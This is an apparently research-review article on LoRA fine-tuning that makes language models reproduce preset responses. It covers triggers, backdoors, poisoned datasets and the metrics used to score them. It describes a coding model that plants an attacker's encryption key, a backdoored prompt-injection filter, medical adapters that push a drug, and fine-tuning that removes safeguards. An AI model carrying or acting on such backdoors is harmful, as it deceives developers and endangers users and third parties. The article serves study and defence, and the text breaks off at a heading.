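# Fine-tuning open-weight language models to reproduce preset responses

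## What does it mean to train a model to give a preset response?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to adapt a general model to a job such as programming or customer service. The same process can teach a model to return a preset response, which is an output that somebody chose before the training began. The output can be an exact string of characters, a false statement, a harmful text or a command.

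A coding assistant could write ordinary, usable code for almost every request, so that a developer who tried it for a week would notice nothing odd. But in response to one particular request, for a function that encrypts data, it writes code containing an encryption key that an attacker chose. The attacker can then decrypt whatever the developer's program encrypts with that key. Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, built a small model that behaves this way.

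The trigger is the input feature that calls up the preset response. It can be a phrase that nobody would type by accident or an everyday question. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists single tokens, long text templates, themes and cues in another language, and recommends thinking of a trigger as a pattern of conditions more than as one string. A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. A poisoned example is a training example that the attacker writes to teach the preset response.

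Research on backdoors in neural networks began with image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier to identify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever a particular sticker was on it. Their backdoored classifiers lost less than 1% in accuracy on clean images, so a user who checked only that accuracy would have accepted them.

### How fine-tuning fixes a response

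A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred steps.

Supervised fine-tuning, the kind that matters here, uses pairs of a prompt $x$ and a desired response $y$. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which for one pair is

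$$L(x,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. If the model gives the desired next token a probability of 1%, that token adds about 4.6 to the loss; at 99% it adds about 0.01. The training program calculates how slightly adjusting each weight would change the loss, moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over the whole set of examples.

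The formula treats a correct proof, a wrong date and a random key the same way, because it has no term for whether $y$ is true, safe or useful. However, the model's earlier training helps more with some responses than others. Most tokens of an ordinary Python function are fairly predictable before fine-tuning starts, but earlier training doesn't make one random key more likely than another, so the model has to store the key's characters. The ordinary examples in the dataset train the model to keep answering other requests normally, so the weights that best fit the whole dataset produce the preset response at the trigger and normal answers elsewhere.

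Anyone who wants to train a model to give a preset response needs a way to change its weights. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center, describes a closed model as one that people reach only through its developer's interface. The developer can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it for what. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, run and alter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because it cannot replace the copies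 people have downloaded.

Customers can fine-tune some closed models too, through services their developers sell. The customer uploads examples but never sees the weights, and the developer can inspect the examples and refuse the job. When the weights are on the customer's own machine, no one else can check the examples or refuse to train on them.

### Low-rank adaptation

A model's weights sit in large matrices, and full fine-tuning changes every number in them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. It leaves each original matrix $W_0$ frozen and trains a small addition beside it. For an input vector $x$, the output of the layer becomes

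$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank, and whoever runs the training chooses it. $B$ starts out as all zeros, so before the first training step the model behaves exactly like the original. (In practice a constant factor also scales the product $BA$.)

A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ each hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072 trained parameters, or 0.8% of the full matrix.

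Hu and colleagues proposed that LoRA's small addition can be enough because the change a model needs to learn a new task has a simple structure. They found that on GPT-3 a rank of one or two could suffice, even though the full matrix had a rank of 12,288. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, tested the idea more widely, with ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models. LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided it was applied to all the layers. It did worse when the dataset held more information than the added parameters could store.

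Even a small set of added parameters seems to have enough capacity to store a preset response. Thinking Machines cited earlier work estimating that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. A rank-1 addition to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has some 3 million parameters, which at that rate could store about 6 million bits, while a random string of 100 letters and digits contains about 600. However, the estimate comes from very long training on artificial data, and a given training run may not store a string even if the parameters have room for it. *The Philosopher's Stone*, a 2025 security conference paper by Dong, Xue and colleagues, lists the small number of parameters among the main difficulties an attacker faces.

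LoRA's more practical benefit is that it reduces the memory needed for training. Running a model requires storing its weights. Training it in full also requires storing, for every weight, how the loss responds to it and the running averages used to set the size of each step. LoRA stores these extra values only for the small matrices. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, 2023) reduced memory further by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits each, which made it possible to fine-tune a model of 65 billion parameters on a single 48 GB graphics processor.

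*Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) gives the memory needed to train a model of 7 billion parameters as roughly 80 to 120 GB for full fine-tuning and 12 GB for the 4-bit variant of LoRA. In *AQLoRA*, Islam (2026) measured 19.1 GiB for a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary LoRA and 10.0 GiB with the 4-bit variant. A 14-billion-parameter model took 12.4 GiB with the 4-bit variant. Large consumer cards hold 24 GB, so all three of Islam's runs would fit on one, but Islam used an older data-centre card, so the results don't show how fast training would be on a consumer card. *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (2025) did use a consumer card, an RTX 4060, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The leading models are far too large for consumer cards, because they now have upwards of a trillion parameters,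 and a trillion weights at 4 bits each take up 500 GB before training begins.

LoRA training produces an adapter, a file that contains only the added matrices. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. Someone who already has the base model can load an adapter in moments, or add $BA$ to $W_0$ once and keep the merged model, which runs at the original speed. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that users have uploaded hundreds of thousands of adapters to public hubs such as Hugging Face, and that people often deploy them after at most a quick check.

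### From an exact string to a general willingness

An image classifier can only pick a label from a list. A language model writes open-ended text, which leaves an attacker much more to choose from, and the published experiments differ a good deal in how much of the output they fix:

- An exact string, such as the key in the coding example. Every token has to be right, since a key with one wrong character is a different key.
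- A fixed label. Lelle's model sorts incoming prompts into harmless ones and "injections", meaning text that tries to hijack an AI system with smuggled instructions. With the trigger present, the backdoored model labels an injection as harmless.
- A required name or word, with the rest of the answer left free. Dong and colleagues ran experiments of this type, in which they counted how often the attacker's keywords turned up.
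- A fixed false claim or recommendation, in whatever wording. Adapters that Dong and colleagues trained for medical questions recommended the attacker's drug in over 92.5% of cases when the trigger was there. PoisonGPT, a doctored model from 2023 that gave a false answer about the first moon landing, belongs here too.
- A general willingness to answer harmful requests. The attacker fixes no text at all and often uses no trigger.

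The last item fits the word "preset" only loosely. It is on the list because it uses the same technique and people cite the results together. Li and colleagues call it safety alignment drift, and reserve "trigger-backdoor insertion" for behaviour that depends on a condition in the input. They add that one attack can produce both.

Success rates from different points on this scale measure different things, but writers often quote them as if they were comparable. Lelle reports 100% attack success for some adapters, but counted an attack as successful if the model printed the intended word out of two possible words, or printed neither. Choosing between the two words at random would succeed 50% of the time. The chance of guessing a random key of 16 letters and digits is about one in 5 × 10²⁸. Longer strings are also harder to reproduce exactly. If a model gives each correct token a probability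 of 90% and the program samples tokens according to their probabilities, the model will reproduce a 50-token string about once in 200 attempts. At 99.9% per token, it will do so 95% of the time. Giving a false recommendation is much easier, because thousands of different sentences would count as a success.

Mixing up these results can create disagreements that are partly about definitions. Lin and colleagues found that later harmless training removed their backdoor, while Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors survived safety training. Lin and colleagues point out that they required the same key, character for character, while Hubinger and colleagues counted a hostile phrase or any code with a security hole as a success. Lin and colleagues also mention that the training data differed, so the choice of measure may explain only part of the disagreement.

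The scale ranks responses by precision, not by the damage they do. Changing a single word of output is a minor achievement, but it lets an attack through if that word is a security filter's verdict.

### Who does the training, and who is harmed

Studies also differ in what they allow the attacker to do. According to the OECD's summary, the 2025 taxonomy of attacks by NIST, the US standards institute, separates data poisoning, supply-chain attacks and misuse. Three attacker positions correspond roughly to these categories.

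One kind of attacker trains a model or adapter and publishes it. According to Lelle, this publisher controls the training data, the training procedure, the tests before release and the description on the download page. The publisher cannot alter the original base model, which users can verify by its checksum, or add text to a user's prompt. The victims are the people who download the file and those who rely on what they build with it, though they may not be the ones who supply the trigger. An outsider who knows the trigger can type it to get past Lelle's filter, while a patient using the medical adapters of Dong and colleagues can set off the response unknowingly by asking an ordinary question about drugs. Two papers on defences, *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) and *LoRA-Patch* (2026), assume this kind of attacker because people now routinely share and reuse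 adapters. Casper and colleagues add that different parties often modify an open-weight model over several rounds, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable for a harm.

Another kind of attacker only slips examples into a dataset that somebody else will train on. According to Li and colleagues, this is the most common assumption in the literature. It is plausible because organisations collect training examples from crowdworkers and open-source communities and have trouble vetting them all. Lin and colleagues also assume an attacker who controls only the dataset. This attacker cannot choose the rank, decide when to stop training or test the result, so a given success rate is more worrying than it would be if the attacker controlled the whole process. The first victim is the developer, who unknowingly builds the backdoor into a legitimate product, followed by the product's users.

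The remaining attacker fine-tunes a downloaded model for private use. The only user is the person who trained the model, so nobody is deceived about it and a hidden trigger would serve no purpose. Training the model to reproduce an exact text is also of little use, because the attacker already has the text. Such a person usually wants a model that no longer refuses, which is the far end of the scale. The harm falls on third parties, such as the target of a fraud or a cyberattack, who never used the model and had no chance to inspect it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. If the maker uploads one of these models with an honest description, the people who download it know what it does, and third parties are still the ones at risk.

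## How is reproduction of a preset response measured?

Researchers test whether an implanted response works by running the trained model on test prompts and scoring the outputs. The right metric depends on how much of the output the attacker preset.

### Scores for an exact text

Exact match is the strictest score. If the preset response has the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and the model writes $\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2, \dots$, then

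$$\mathrm{EM} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_t = y_t \text{ for every } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reproduction rate is the average exact-match score over all attempts. Exact match suits keys and commands, which one wrong character can make useless. However, a response that misses one character scores zero, the same as a response about something else.

Token accuracy gives partial credit:

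$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_t = y_t]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when a token is right and 0 when it is wrong. Lin and colleagues used a similar score, the percentage of the key's characters that the model got right. Partial credit shows whether training is making progress, but a key that is only 90% correct can't decrypt anything. The score also depends on how the program aligns the model's output with the preset response. If the program compares them position by position and the model drops one character early on, almost everything afterwards counts as wrong.

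A program can calculate token accuracy by supplying the correct earlier tokens at every step or by letting the model continue from its own output, as it would in use. The results can be very different, because in the second case one wrong token changes the text that all later predictions depend on, and the rest often goes wrong too. *How LoRA Remembers?* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports many training runs that ended with both average loss and token accuracy near zero. This can't happen if the program supplies the correct earlier tokens. A token that the model misses has a probability of at most 50%, and therefore a loss of at least 0.69, so a model that missed nearly every token would have an average loss of about 0.69 or more.

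Perplexity doesn't require the model to write anything. The program feeds the preset text through the model and records the probability of each token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicts the text with certainty. A perplexity of 2 means the model's average uncertainty per token equals that of a coin toss. Perplexity can improve long before the model gets a whole response right, but because it is an average, it can be low even when the model predicts one token badly. Lin and colleagues also calculated it over the whole response, including the ordinary code around the key, which is easier to predict than the key.

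One adapter had a perplexity of 1.03 but returned only 47 of the 100 characters in its key. Another had a slightly worse perplexity, 1.04, and returned all 100. The first adapter therefore scored nearly perfectly on perplexity, about half on character accuracy and zero on exact match.

### Why the decoding rule matters

The program that runs a model needs a rule for choosing each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling at temperature 1 draws tokens at random, with exactly the probabilities that the model computed. (Lower temperatures favour the probable tokens more strongly, and close to zero the result is the same as greedy decoding.)

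The chance of sampling the whole preset text at temperature 1 is the product of its token probabilities, which follows directly from the perplexity:

$$P(y \mid x) = \mathrm{PPL}^{-N}$$

If a model gives a 100-token text a perplexity of 1.04, the probability of sampling the whole text exactly at temperature 1 is $1.04^{-100}$, or about 2%. If the model is equally sure of every token, each has a probability of about 96%, and greedy decoding returns the text every time. The same model with the same prompt therefore has a reproduction rate of 2% under sampling and 100% under greedy decoding, so a reported rate can't be interpreted without the decoding rule.

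As Xu and colleagues point out, greedy decoding always picks the right token when its probability is above 50%, because no other token can be more probable. If every token in a 100-token text had a probability of 51%, greedy decoding would always return the text, while sampling would return it about once in 10²⁹ attempts.

Greedy decoding can also miss a text that sampling finds fairly easily. Suppose that a second model gives 99 of the 100 tokens a probability of 99.9%, but gives the remaining one only 10% and prefers a wrong token in its place:

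| Measure | Every token at 96% | 99 tokens at 99.9%, one at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Token accuracy, correct earlier tokens supplied | 100% | 99% |
| Exact match, greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| Chance of the whole text, sampling at temperature 1 | 2% | 9% |

The second model has the better perplexity and is more likely to produce the text by sampling, yet it always fails under greedy decoding.

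*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case of this in text that models had memorised from their ordinary training data. At one point in a 50-token passage, the correct token was the model's second choice, so greedy decoding diverged from the passage. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step returned the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

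If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-q)^n$. At 2% per attempt, it takes 35 attempts to have an even chance of seeing the text, and about 150 to have a 95% chance. Someone who can recognise the text they want can keep trying, but a developer who asks a coding assistant for a function may ask only once.

The number of attempts can change which of two models appears to reproduce more training text. Hayes and colleagues extracted more training text from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but more from GPT-Neo when they allowed repeated sampling.

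The perplexity formula also casts doubt on Lin and colleagues' suggestion that sampling could still reproduce their longer keys, which greedy decoding had failed to return, because the perplexities were low. Their lowest perplexity for a 1,000-character key was 1.12. Even if that key were only 500 tokens long, the chance of sampling all of it would be $1.12^{-500}$, or about 2 in 10²⁵.

The decoding rule seems to matter much less when many different outputs count as a success. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained models to include a chosen word in one kind of writing, such as poems. On the three models where they compared decoding rules, the average success rate was 38.4% with greedy decoding and 38.9% with sampling.

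### Scores for free text

Sun and colleagues scored their models by keyword match. Let $S(x)$ be 1 if the output for prompt $x$ contains at least one of the attacker's words, and 0 if it contains none. The attack success rate over a set $T$ of target prompts is then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} S(x)$$

Keyword matching takes little compute and anyone can repeat it, but it can miss preset responses and count unrelated ones. A search for the whole word "Guatemala" misses "Guatemalan", which Sun and colleagues acknowledge may make their rates too low. They used "birds" as another keyword, and many poems mention birds even without an attack. Keyword matching also doesn't account for how a word is used, so it can't distinguish a recommendation of a drug from a warning against it when both contain the drug's name.

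For a false recommendation, it makes more sense to count changed decisions. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, counted an attack as successful when it altered a positive answer that the baseline model had given. For their question about whether a patient should have a COVID-19 vaccine, the natural way to write this as a rate is

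$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{patients for whom only the baseline model recommends the vaccine}}{\text{patients for whom the baseline model recommends it}}$$

This score measures the harm more directly than a keyword count does, but it leaves out patients to whom the baseline model already gave bad advice, and they can be the majority. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine for only 8% of about 200 patients, so the score covers roughly 16 of them. It also doesn't account for the model's reasons, so a correct recommendation with a false and frightening explanation doesn't count as a success for the attacker.

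When the attacker wants a model that is generally willing to help with harmful requests, researchers have no keyword or single decision to look for, so they usually have another program judge each output. The success rate is the share of outputs that the program marks as harmful. The program may check each output against a list of refusal phrases, or it may be a classifier trained to spot unsafe text or a language model with written instructions.

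In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight such evaluators to the same 1,040 outputs. The outputs were two Llama models' responses to harmful requests, under an attack that works through the prompt, without fine-tuning. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. One of the researchers also labelled every output by hand and got 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Whether the older or the newer model looked more vulnerable depended on the evaluator, while the hand labels showed little difference between them.

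All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the outputs, nearly all of which they rejected. They disagreed on 112, including 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled as successes.

Some of the disagreement came from scoring choices. One judge model rated outputs from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% if ratings of 3 or more counted as successes but 1.3% if only 5s did. Some also came from evaluators measuring different things. One model, asked to write fake news, wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. A search for refusal phrases counts this as a success because the model complied, but a person judging whether the text could hurt anyone probably would not.

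These problems affect large differences between attacks less than small ones. Wan and colleagues also tested a much stronger attack, and its success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the weaker attack's, depending on the evaluator. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that several judges can agree and still be wrong, and that their errors can inflate success rates. Wan and colleagues recommend checking the evaluator against a small sample labelled by people.

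### Three controls

A model can have a high attack success rate because it is broken. In Lelle's test of a security filter, for example, the attacker's goal was to get hostile prompts labelled as harmless. A filter that labelled everything as harmless would have an attack success rate of 100%.

Measuring accuracy on clean inputs guards against this mistake. This accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. Lelle's test set had 116 prompts, of which 60 were hostile, so a filter that called everything harmless would get only 48% right. Lelle also reports clean recall, the share of hostile prompts that the filter still catches when the trigger is absent, which would be zero for such a filter. Any accuracy test covers only the abilities that somebody thought to test.

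The spillover rate measures how often the preset content turns up where the attacker did not want it. For a set $B$ of non-target prompts,

$$\mathrm{SOR} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} S(x)$$

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) used an early version of this check on classifiers such as face recognition systems. It measured how often a wrong trigger had the same effect as the right one, and set 0% as the goal for an effective attack.

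A spillover rate depends heavily on which prompts the researcher picks. Prompts that resemble the trigger are a harder test than unrelated ones, so a rate near zero on unrelated prompts is little evidence that the model will ignore similar ones. Some of Lelle's adapters responded to phrases that were similar to the trigger but had never appeared in training. Lin and colleagues included a reworded version of their trigger prompt, and the example they print contains no key.

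The remaining control is a model fine-tuned in the same way on clean data. Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour even when nobody has tampered with the examples, so comparing a poisoned model with the original mixes the effect of the poisoning with that of fine-tuning itself. Yang and colleagues trained this control, and the effect of poisoning looks much larger against it than against the original Llama-2 70B. The model fine-tuned on clean data recommended the vaccine for 87% of patients, the original for 8% and the poisoned version for 2%.

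The same control can also make an attack look weaker. The original Llama-3.3 70B recommended X-rays for 74% of patients, and the poisoned version recommended them for 100%. Fine-tuning on clean data alone raised the rate to 88%, so about half of the apparent effect did not come from the poisoned examples.

### How many prompts and how many training runs

Suppose that a researcher tries 60 non-target prompts and the preset content never appears. If the true spillover rate is $s$, the chance of this result is $(1-s)^{60}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

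$$s = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

At 95% confidence, the test rules out only spillover rates above about 5%. A model that gave the attacker's content in response to one ordinary prompt in fifty would still pass about 30% of the time. To bring the limit below 1%, the researcher would need 299 prompts with no spillover. Likewise, a score of 100% on Lelle's 60 hostile prompts is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 95%.

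The usual formula for error bars hides this uncertainty. It estimates the standard error of a rate $\hat{p}$ from $n$ prompts as $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, which is exactly zero when $\hat{p}$ is 0 or 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods for small test sets, including the Wilson interval. For 0 out of 60, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 6%. (It is slightly wider than the calculation above because it allows for error in both directions.)

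Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing from the observed results, has the same weakness. If every result is a zero, every redraw is all zeros too. Yang and colleagues used this method, and some of their intervals run from 100% to 100%. With 200 patients, a Wilson interval would start at about 98%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared the methods on yes-or-no scores. The 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 69% of the time with 15 test items and 91% with 100. Wilson intervals contained it close to 95% of the time throughout.

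All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Sun and colleagues measured spillover on 500 prompts, 10 from each of 50 tasks. If a model wrongly produces the preset word mainly in one or two tasks, these prompts are less informative than 500 unrelated ones.

Testing more prompts also can't show whether the attack would work again in a new training run. A number called the seed controls the random choices made in training. In Lelle's experiments, it determined which examples were poisoned, the starting values of the adapter and the order of the training data. These choices hardly affect the result when an attack is far too weak or much stronger than it needs to be, but they can determine whether an attack works when its strength is near the minimum needed.

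Lelle first trained one adapter for each of several widely spaced counts of poisoned examples. Attack success jumped from 2% at one count to 100% at the next. Lelle then trained three adapters at each of ten counts in between and found that success rose unevenly rather than all at once. In one case, adding a single poisoned example lowered the average success rate from 79% to 69%, and adding another raised it to 92%.

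The dip is almost certainly noise. The three adapters averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so the standard error of that average is about 13 points. Testing on only 60 prompts would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. Once the attack worked reliably, the standard deviation fell to between 2 and 6 points. A threshold based on one training run per setting could therefore be off by several examples in either direction.

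### Memory and capability

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that when a model outputs a long text from its training data, researchers generally take this as evidence that it memorised the text. Coincidence is a poor explanation for such a match. Hayes and colleagues compared emails from a model's training data with emails that were not in it. Using a lenient standard and a very large number of attempts, they could extract more than 5% of the training emails but less than 1% of the others.

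Testing a model only on questions it saw in training doesn't show whether it memorised the answers or learned to work them out. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 500 examples of a rule that takes two numbers $x$ and $y$ and returns $3x + 5y + 7$. With ordinary fine-tuning at rank 16, the model correctly answered 100% of the test questions it had seen in training, but only 41% of those it hadn't.

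The difference between reciting a preset response and being able to produce it without training on it matters most when the response is dangerous. If someone trains a model on a hazardous document and then shows the model reciting it, this proves that the person already had the document. It gives no evidence that the model could have written the document or could answer a related question that the document leaves open. To test for those abilities, a researcher needs questions whose answers were not in the fine-tuning data and someone who can check the model's answers.

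A reproduction rate also does not measure whether the output is true, because it only compares the output with the text that the attacker chose. If the attacker chose a wrong date for the moon landing, a model that gives that date every time has a reproduction rate of 100%.

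## How much text can a low-rank adapter reproduce word for word?

The coding model with the planted encryption key comes from an experiment by Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They took 1,000 programming questions with answers and replaced about 200 of them with copies of a single request for an encryption function, paired with a response containing a random key. They made four such datasets, with keys of different lengths, and used each one to train adapters of five ranks for Gemini Nano, a model with 1.8 billion parameters. Training went through the data up to 100 times, so the same key could appear up to about 20,000 times.

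The table shows how many characters of the key each of the 20 models returned under greedy decoding:

| Key length | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 | 32 | 47 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 33 | 59 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 24 |

Only the adapters of rank 32 and 64 returned the whole 100-character key. No model got beyond 59 characters of the 1,000-character key. The table matches the claim in Lin and colleagues' abstract of keys of up to 100 characters, but not the claim in their introduction of verbatim responses of up to 10,000 characters.

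Some of the lower scores may be partly due to chance. If a program compares two strings position by position, a random string of letters and digits will match a 1,000-character key in about 16 places, so chance could account for nearly half of the scores of 33 and 36. On the 10,000-character key, chance would give about 160 matches, but the best model scored 24, so either the models stopped writing long before the end or the score covers only part of what they wrote.

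Lin and colleagues report that their successful models never returned any part of the key in response to other prompts. They had set aside 500 ordinary coding examples for this kind of test. If they used them all, the result rules out the models returning parts of the key on more than about 0.6% of similar prompts.

The longer keys test recall more than they test damage, because the encryption function in the code the models learned to write uses only the first 16 characters of the key.

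The paper contains several errors, some of which make its results less trustworthy. The text says the shortest key is 16 characters long, but the table says 10, even though it lists scores of up to 16 for that key. Sixteen must be right, because the encryption method, AES, doesn't accept a 10-character key.

The text also gives a perplexity below 1.5 for both longer keys at rank 64, but the table lists 1.12 for the 1,000-character key and about 53 million for the 10,000-character one. A model that guessed every token at random would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is at most a few hundred thousand. Either the model gave the right tokens far less probability than random guessing would, or the calculation is wrong.

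The rank-16 run on the shortest key is also odd. The model returned nothing, although the rank-8 adapter returned the whole key, so too few parameters can't be the reason. The rank-16 model's perplexity was 538, not far below the 750 or more of the models from which Lin and colleagues had removed the key by further training. The training run may have failed, or another saved version may have recalled the key better, since Lin and colleagues picked the version with the lowest loss on evaluation examples, not the one with the best recall. They report one result for each combination of rank and key length, so a reader can't tell a failed run from a real limit anywhere in the table.

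The perplexity formula showed that sampling would not recover the longer keys, contrary to the paper's suggestion. If the 1,000-character key is about 500 tokens long, the perplexity would have to fall from 1.12 to about 1.01 for even one attempt in 150 to succeed.

Gemini Nano is Google's model for phones, not a typical open-weight release, so the experiment doesn't directly show how the same training would affect models that people can download and alter, such as Llama or Qwen.

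### A formula for memory under LoRA

Xu and colleagues tested the open-weight models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B over a much wider range of ranks and lengths. They trained the adapters only on the target text, with no ordinary examples mixed in. In one test, the target was a passage of 50 to 10,000 tokens, and they replaced between 0% and 100% of its tokens with random ones. In the other, the target was a phone book, and the model had to return the right number for each name. The adapters changed only one or two of the model's layers.

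Xu and colleagues found that one formula described how much an adapter had learned:

$$\Delta L = C\, r^{\alpha}\, \ell^{-\beta} + b$$

$\Delta L$ is the fall in average loss per token over training, $r$ is the rank, and $\ell$ is the length of the target text in tokens (for a phone book, the combined length of all the numbers). The constant $C$ depends on the model and the kind of text, and $b$ is a fixed offset. The exponent $\alpha$ measures how much rank helps, with each doubling of the rank multiplying the first term by $2^{\alpha}$. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly the gain per token shrinks as the text gets longer.

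If an adapter could store a fixed amount of information and spread it evenly over the text, doubling the length would halve the gain per token, and $\beta$ would be 1. If that amount also grew in proportion to the adapter's parameters, $\alpha$ would be 1. Xu and colleagues report how well the formula fits but not the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ they obtained, so readers can't compare their adapters with either case.

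The formula fits very well, explaining 98.1% of the variation in $\Delta L$ for Llama and 99.0% for Qwen on the phone books. With all the mixtures of ordinary and random text pooled together, it explained 98.7% and 98.3%. However, Xu and colleagues left out every run with a final loss of 0.69 or less, where memorisation had gone furthest. The formula must eventually fail in that range, because its predicted $\Delta L$ grows without limit as the rank rises, while the loss can't fall below zero. It therefore describes partly memorised text, and a good fit doesn't mean that the model can reproduce the text.

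### How one token can spoil a text

The cut-off of 0.69 is the loss of a token with a probability of 50%, and greedy decoding always picks a token whose probability is above that level. It also picks a token with a probability of 30% if the strongest rival has 20%. Nothing in the model needs to change at 50%, although Xu and colleagues call this point a "deterministic phase transition", which suggests a sudden change.

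The guarantee applies to single tokens, so a low average loss does not ensure exact reproduction. In the earlier example, where one token in a 100-token text had a probability of 10%, the average loss was only about 0.02, but greedy decoding always failed.

One wrong token usually leads to more, because the adapter isn't trained to continue after an error. Grammar and meaning may help the model return to the original text in ordinary prose, but not in a random string, which lacks both.

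In the random-text experiments on Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues found positions where the probability of the correct token stayed below 50% even as they raised the rank. The first such position was closely correlated with where the output first went wrong (rank correlation 0.91 over 155 cases). The 153rd token alone accounted for 28% of all first failures, though that share probably reflects the particular random text they used. A model that goes wrong at token 153 of a 10,000-token text and never recovers gets only 1.5% of the tokens right, however low its average loss.

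The same arithmetic may explain the most puzzling result in Lin and colleagues' table, where the rank-16 adapter had a slightly better perplexity on the 100-character key than the rank-32 adapter but returned only 47 characters. If the whole response is about 150 tokens long, a perplexity of 1.03 means a total loss of about 4.4. With that loss, up to six tokens could have a probability below 50%, and one can be enough to make greedy decoding choose a wrong token. The rank-32 adapter had a larger total loss, about 5.9, but it must have been distributed so that the right token was always the most likely.

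### How many phone numbers an adapter can hold

The phone-book test is a stricter measure than the average loss, because a number counts only if every digit is right. With ordinary fine-tuning, Xu and colleagues obtained these exact-match rates:

| Rank | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 17.4% |
| 4 | 18.7% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 28.0% | 55.5% |
| 16 | 37.8% | 84.8% |
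| 32 | 47.0% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 59.3% | 100.0% |

Each figure is an average over eight phone books, which contain between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of phone numbers. Accuracy rises with rank in both models. The table doesn't show that Qwen memorizes better than Llama, because Qwen had fewer numbers to learn. Llama uses about four tokens per phone number and Qwen about ten, so 32,000 tokens hold about 8,000 numbers for Llama and only 3,200 for Qwen.

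On completely random text, Llama instead did better than Qwen. At rank 16, Llama reproduced 94.7% of the tokens correctly, averaged over 13 lengths, and Qwen reproduced 33.1%. Even at rank 256, Qwen reached only 47.7%. The comparison is again uneven, because the random tokens came from Qwen's vocabulary and the adapters were on different layers in the two models. A rank that is enough for one model and kind of text may be far too low for another.

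The Llama result also shows that 100 characters is not a general limit. Seven of the 13 texts were at least 3,000 tokens long, and the model must have got at least 90% of the tokens right on at least one of those seven to average 94.7%. An improved training method proposed by Xu and colleagues raised the average to 100%.

### Capacity in bits

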